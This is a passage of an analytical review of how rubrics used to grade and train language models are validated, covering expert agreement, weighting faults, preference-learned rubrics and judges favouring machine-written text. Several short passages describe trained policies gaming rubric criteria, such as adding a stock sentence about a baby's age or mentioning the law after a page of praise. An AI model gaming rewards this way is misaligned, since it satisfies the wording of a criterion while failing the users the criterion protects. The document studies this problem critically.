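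*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers usually assess a rubric by how well judges agree when using it, or by how much a model improves when trained on it. Neither method detects a rubric that is "internally consistent, interpretable, but measuring the wrong thing." *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) similarly objects that current methods largely assume their rubrics are correct.

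Gunjal and colleagues say rubric items give feedback "aligned with expert intent." Their use of reference answers makes this plausible, but a language model chose the criteria, and a reference answer doesn't show how much each of its points matters. Fixed attributes have the same weakness. HelpSteer, for example, includes verbosity because people tend to prefer longer responses.

### Four ways to test a criterion

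Suppose a rubric for the parent's question includes the criterion "explains why the baby's age matters." Researchers could test it in four ways.

| Test | What researchers would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Judge agreement | Do the judge and paediatricians agree on which replies contain the explanation? |
| Preference prediction | Do paediatricians who haven't seen the rubric prefer replies that contain it? |
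| Optimisation | Do they still prefer such replies after training has made the policy produce them? |
| Outcomes | Do more parents have their babies examined in time? |

A criterion can pass some of these tests and fail others. A judge and a doctor might agree perfectly on whether a reply ends with a bulleted summary, even if the summary helps nobody. Before training, replies that explain why age matters may be better mainly because knowledgeable writers tend to include the explanation, but a trained policy can add one stock sentence about age to a careless reply. A doctor might also prefer a thorough reply that a tired parent never finishes reading.

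Researchers often test preference prediction, usually on public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench, and some test judge agreement. Optimisation tests are newer and rarely use people as the standard. Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. relied on stronger language models, while Tian et al. asked five students. None of the three teams measured outcomes for users.

### Whether judges mark as experts do

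The most reassuring results are on how well model judges agree with human experts. OpenAI reported that HealthBench's model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that their strong training judge matched human experts' marks about as closely as much more expensive reference models did.

RAND, an American research organisation, found larger errors when it tested automated graders on open-ended answers, with averages ranging from 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader that used a single rubric did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. This supports replacing non-expert graders with automated ones, but many rubrics for medicine and science need expert judgment.

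A judge's scoring errors harm GRPO training when they vary between responses. Suppose two responses deserve 50% and 60%, but the judge scores the first nine points too high and the second nine points too low. They then receive 59% and 51%, so training reinforces the worse response.

A judge can also mark every criterion correctly while the rubric misses what an expert would object to. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on open scientific problems, separates these two problems. Scientists read three AI-written follow-ups to one of their own papers, produced by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and criticise them. The researchers then calculate two figures:

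- Rubric coverage: the share of the expert's criticisms that at least one rubric item addresses.
- Matching assessments: among the covered criticisms, the share on which the automated verdict agrees with the expert.

If a scientist makes ten criticisms and the rubric covers six of them, coverage is 60%. If the judge agrees with the scientist on three of those six, matching is 50%, and only three of the ten criticisms affect the score as they should. A better judge could raise that number to six, but raising it further would require new criteria.

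The researchers wrote the rubrics before the scientists saw any AI-written paper, so the scientists' criticisms are independent evidence. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper followed the requested direction, which is what the rubrics are meant to measure. They made another 206 when asked about major weaknesses and scientific quality. A rubric could therefore work as intended and still cover only a small part of what experts dislike about a paper.

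### Rubrics with the wrong weights

Aich and colleagues, most of them at Snorkel AI, tried to find faults in rubrics without training a model. They examined 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

One of their measures is the content validity ratio, which Charles Lawshe introduced in 1975 for employment tests. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential. With N panel members and n votes for "essential",

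content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Aich and colleagues then checked whether criteria with higher ratios also had larger weights. In an invented example, the warfarin rubric has its weights in the wrong order:

| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes out of 5 | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
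| Warns of bleeding | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Offers a safer alternative | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Is clear and brief | 5 | 1 | −0.6 |

The weights rank the criteria in the reverse of the panel's order, so the rank correlation is −1. A response that omits the warning can still earn 80% of the points.

Aich and colleagues could calculate this correlation for 48 real rubrics. It averaged only 0.195 and was negative for ten, which they describe as weighting their criteria backwards.

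However, the "expert panel" was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, such as a cardiologist and a clinical documentation auditor. The result therefore shows that human experts and a language model disagreed, and the humans may have been right. With only five votes, many criteria get the same ratio, so a small negative correlation could be due to chance. A panel of real specialists would have to repeat the exercise before anyone could conclude that a fifth of expert rubrics have their priorities reversed.

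Another result depends less on whether the panel was right. On average, a response could fail one criterion that most of the panel called essential and still keep up to 95% of the score. This is partly due to the rubric's length, since failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria always removes 5% of the score. A longer rubric can cover more of a task, but it also reduces the effect of each important failure on the score unless the developer gives that criterion more weight or makes it a requirement.

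### Finding known faults

Aich and colleagues damaged the 60 rubrics in known ways to test whether their measures could identify a fault. They deleted or duplicated criteria, merged separate ones, introduced subjective wording and made criteria easier to exploit, producing 720 faulty versions. A simple classifier used 17 measurements to identify which of eight faults a rubric had. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubrics and named the correct fault 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of undamaged rubrics as sound.

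The classifier relied on measurements of change from the original, undamaged rubric. A developer with a new rubric has no undamaged version to compare it with. The experiment shows that different faults affect the measurements differently, but it doesn't yet show that the method can diagnose an unfamiliar rubric.

When the researchers moved weight from essential criteria to inessential ones, 16 of the 17 measurements did not change, because they depend only on the text of the criteria. Reviewing only the wording of a rubric can therefore miss badly assigned weights.

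Merging several criteria into one also raised average measured relevance, because a compound criterion covers more of the task. A rubric generator rewarded for relevance could therefore learn to write compound criteria, which the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested often graded incorrectly. Training policies on the clean and damaged rubrics would show how much each fault matters, but Aich and colleagues have not done this.

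### Learning criteria from human preferences

Rubric writers can also use human preferences to learn which criteria matter. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of reports, and at least three people judged each pair. They chose the report they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and how well it met the request. The dataset contains 5,651 pairs.

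The researchers then trained a model to write a weighted rubric from the request alone. A judge scored both reports in a pair against the rubric, and the model received a reward of +1 if the experts' preferred report scored higher and −1 otherwise. A further reward came from a language model's rating of the rubric itself, and badly formatted rubrics lost a point. On requests held out from training, the rubrics predicted the experts' majority choice as follows:

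| Source of the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before training | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 rewarded by a language model's rating of its rubrics | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 rewarded for matching human preferences | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 with both rewards | 65.7% |

The general criteria did no better than chance, which is the clearest evidence here that a reasonable-looking fixed list can fail to predict what experts prefer. But the test was hard, because the researchers had removed obviously poor reports and kept the two best for each request. A general list might still separate good reports from bad ones.

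Writing a rubric added little by itself. GPT-5 chose the preferred report 60.3% of the time when it rated each one without a rubric, only half a percentage point less than with its own rubrics. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen3 model came from human preferences.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit on accuracy, and say that their model closes most of the gap to it. But the model has to predict the majority vote of several experts, which can be easier to predict than one expert's choice. Suppose 83% of experts would favour the better report in every pair. Two of them would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always chose the favoured report would match the majority of three about 92% of the time. The limit would be near 71% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, so the learned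 rubrics may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

The researchers also used the rubrics to train a research agent. On DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports, it scored 41.8 overall without this training, 42.9 with the general criteria, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned rubrics. Language models graded these reports, so although the study has good human evidence on preference prediction, it has none on whether people would prefer the trained agent's reports.

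### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so one shortcut is to have the judge write its own criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara tested how this affects accuracy. They used 300 pairs of responses from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. For each pair, they selected one good and one bad rubric from five that the judge's base model had written.

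| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judge did worse with a bad rubric than with none, as GPT-4o had in the JudgeBench experiment by Shen, Qiu and colleagues. But the size of the effect is partly circular, because GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the correct response from the incorrect one. A highly rated rubric was therefore almost bound to help the judge choose correctly.

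Their method, C2, trains the judge to reject rubrics that would mislead it. The model writes 16 rubrics for a pair whose better response is already known, and the researchers measure how each one changes the judge's choice:

margin = log P(correct choice) − log P(incorrect choice)

Suppose that without a rubric, the judge gives the correct choice a probability of 60%, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% counts as neither, because the judge would still choose correctly. The researchers use the most helpful and most misleading rubrics to train a rubric writer, and they train the judge to tell the two apart. If the judge labels a new rubric misleading, it ignores that rubric when comparing the responses.

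C2 raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%, about the same as using rubrics from a model four times larger. It raised Tulu3-8B's accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3%, far below the 70.4% reached with the larger model's rubrics. C2's ability to reject a rubric helped most when many rubrics were bad. As the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%.

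C2 connects rubrics to preferences that are not necessarily human. Its 5,000 training pairs come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and GPT models also judged the policies trained with C2. The paper's four preference benchmarks provide more independent evidence, because C2 was not trained on them.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge in turns, on the grounds that training them separately gives worse evaluations. This could help the two models work together, but they could also learn the same mistake as they adapt to each other, so the preferences used to train them have to be sound.

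*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model explain why people preferred one image to another, then discards the explanation if a judge using it doesn't make the same choice. This is a weak filter, since "has a blue background" could explain a single choice. Comparisons the rubric writer hasn't seen are a better test. On one such set, the method raised GPT-5's agreement with human choices from 72.4% to 76.1%.

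### When judges prefer machine-written text

In September 2026, researchers at Meta reported a case in which standard judging seemed to reward the wrong thing. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer science papers and had a language model write a replacement within about 15% of the original's length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as both writer and judge, and the judges saw each original and its replacement in both orders.

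The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. Meta attributes this to rubrics that rewarded breadth and fluency and penalised deliberate omissions. An expert might omit a side result from an introduction because it distracts from the main point, but the introduction would then lose marks if the rubric had an item for that result.

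*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes a remedy called expert-Aligned Rubrics (XAR). The method splits each example of expert writing into a context and a continuation. A model writes its own continuations from the same context, and a rubric generator learns to write criteria that score the human text as far above the machine text as possible. A policy then trains against these rubrics and writes new continuations, and the process repeats until the generator can no longer find criteria that score the human text higher.

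On sections from five held-out papers, the average human score started 4.2 points below the machine score and finished 2.76 points above it after seven rounds of revision. Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B in three areas, scoring each on a scale where human writing gets 10:

- Paper sections: the best version scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics.
- Stories: the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the next-best model.
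- Wikipedia articles: the score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

There is much less evidence from human judgments. Meta's researchers compared sections for their own papers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2. Readers who compared stories, also without knowing which model had written them, preferred the trained model by 19 to 1. These 38 judgments suggest that training improved the writing in both areas, although the method's own developers made the 18 judgments on paper sections. None of them compared the expert originals with the machine-written replacements.

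The judges chose wrongly only if the published section is better. That's a reasonable assumption for carefully selected papers, but some published introductions are poor, and a model might improve them. A blind comparison by researchers in the same field would show how often the judges were wrong.

The assumption also affects what the rubric generator learns. *Aligning Autoresearch* compares its method to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. A rubric generator trained this way can use any difference between human and machine text, including those unrelated to quality. A commercial AI detector relied on such unrelated differences in the writing tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

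*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) avoids this assumption by having expert writers mark the passages they find objectionable, including in 150 news articles. "Slop" commonly means bland or low-quality machine-written text. Marked passages take longer to collect than published papers, but they show which features bothered a reader and so give criteria a firmer basis.

### Preferences are also proxies

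All of this evidence treats human preferences or expert writing as the standard, but a defender of fixed criteria could reply that preferences are also proxies for quality. People may choose a response because it is long, flattering or confident. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read calls it well established that non-experts are bad at identifying machine-written text in blind comparisons and modestly but consistently prefer it.

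If so, Meta's judges may have agreed with the general public while disagreeing with experts. The right group to ask depends on the text. Researchers in the field are the main audience for a paper's introduction, so their opinion should count most, but a children's story that only professional editors enjoy has failed. A developer has to decide whose preferences a criterion should predict before testing it against them.

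Even the right people can judge badly if they can't see the consequences of a response. Because the parent doesn't know that waiting is dangerous, she may prefer the warm reply that tells her to wait. Paediatricians would judge the replies better, and tracking what happened to the babies would be better still.

Preferences are opinions, so predicting them is not final proof that criteria measure quality. Untested criteria also come from someone's opinion, usually with less checking. Comparing these two imperfect standards can still expose a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them, so at least one of the standards had to be a poor guide to overall quality.

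### Criteria that express norms

Other criteria aren't meant to predict what people like. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on an illegal business plan, and the rubric requires the reply to point out that the plan is illegal. Many users might prefer a reply that praises the idea. The criterion would then predict preferences poorly, but the developer would still be right to keep it. Rules about honesty, privacy and respect for other people are often criteria of this kind.

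The developer should defend such a criterion differently, by explaining why the rule is right and who had the authority to adopt it. Bai and colleagues admitted that they chose the principles for Constitutional AI in a fairly ad hoc way, and better preference data would not have solved that problem.

When a criterion states a norm, judges still have to recognise when a reply breaks it, and agree with each other. A policy optimised against the criterion might also learn to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose, for example by mentioning the law in the last line of a page of praise.

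One way to separate norms from predictions is to ask whether the developer would keep a criterion after learning that it made no difference to anyone's understanding, decisions or wellbeing. The developer would probably keep a rule against lying, but would drop RubricHub's ten points for using the exact phrase "dependent rubor", because the only reason to require that phrase is that it might help the patient.

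Giving points for the bleeding warning rests partly on a prediction that a man who reads it is less likely to take ibuprofen, which a study could test. It also rests on the view that patients should know about serious risks, which would remain even if the warning rarely changed what they did. The study could help a developer decide whether the warning should be worth five points or two, and whether a different wording would work better.

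Most current rubric content seems closer to a prediction about what will make an answer better. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, specific statements and lists of items made up about two-thirds of the weight. Developers generally include these because they should make an answer more accurate or useful, and researchers can test whether they do.
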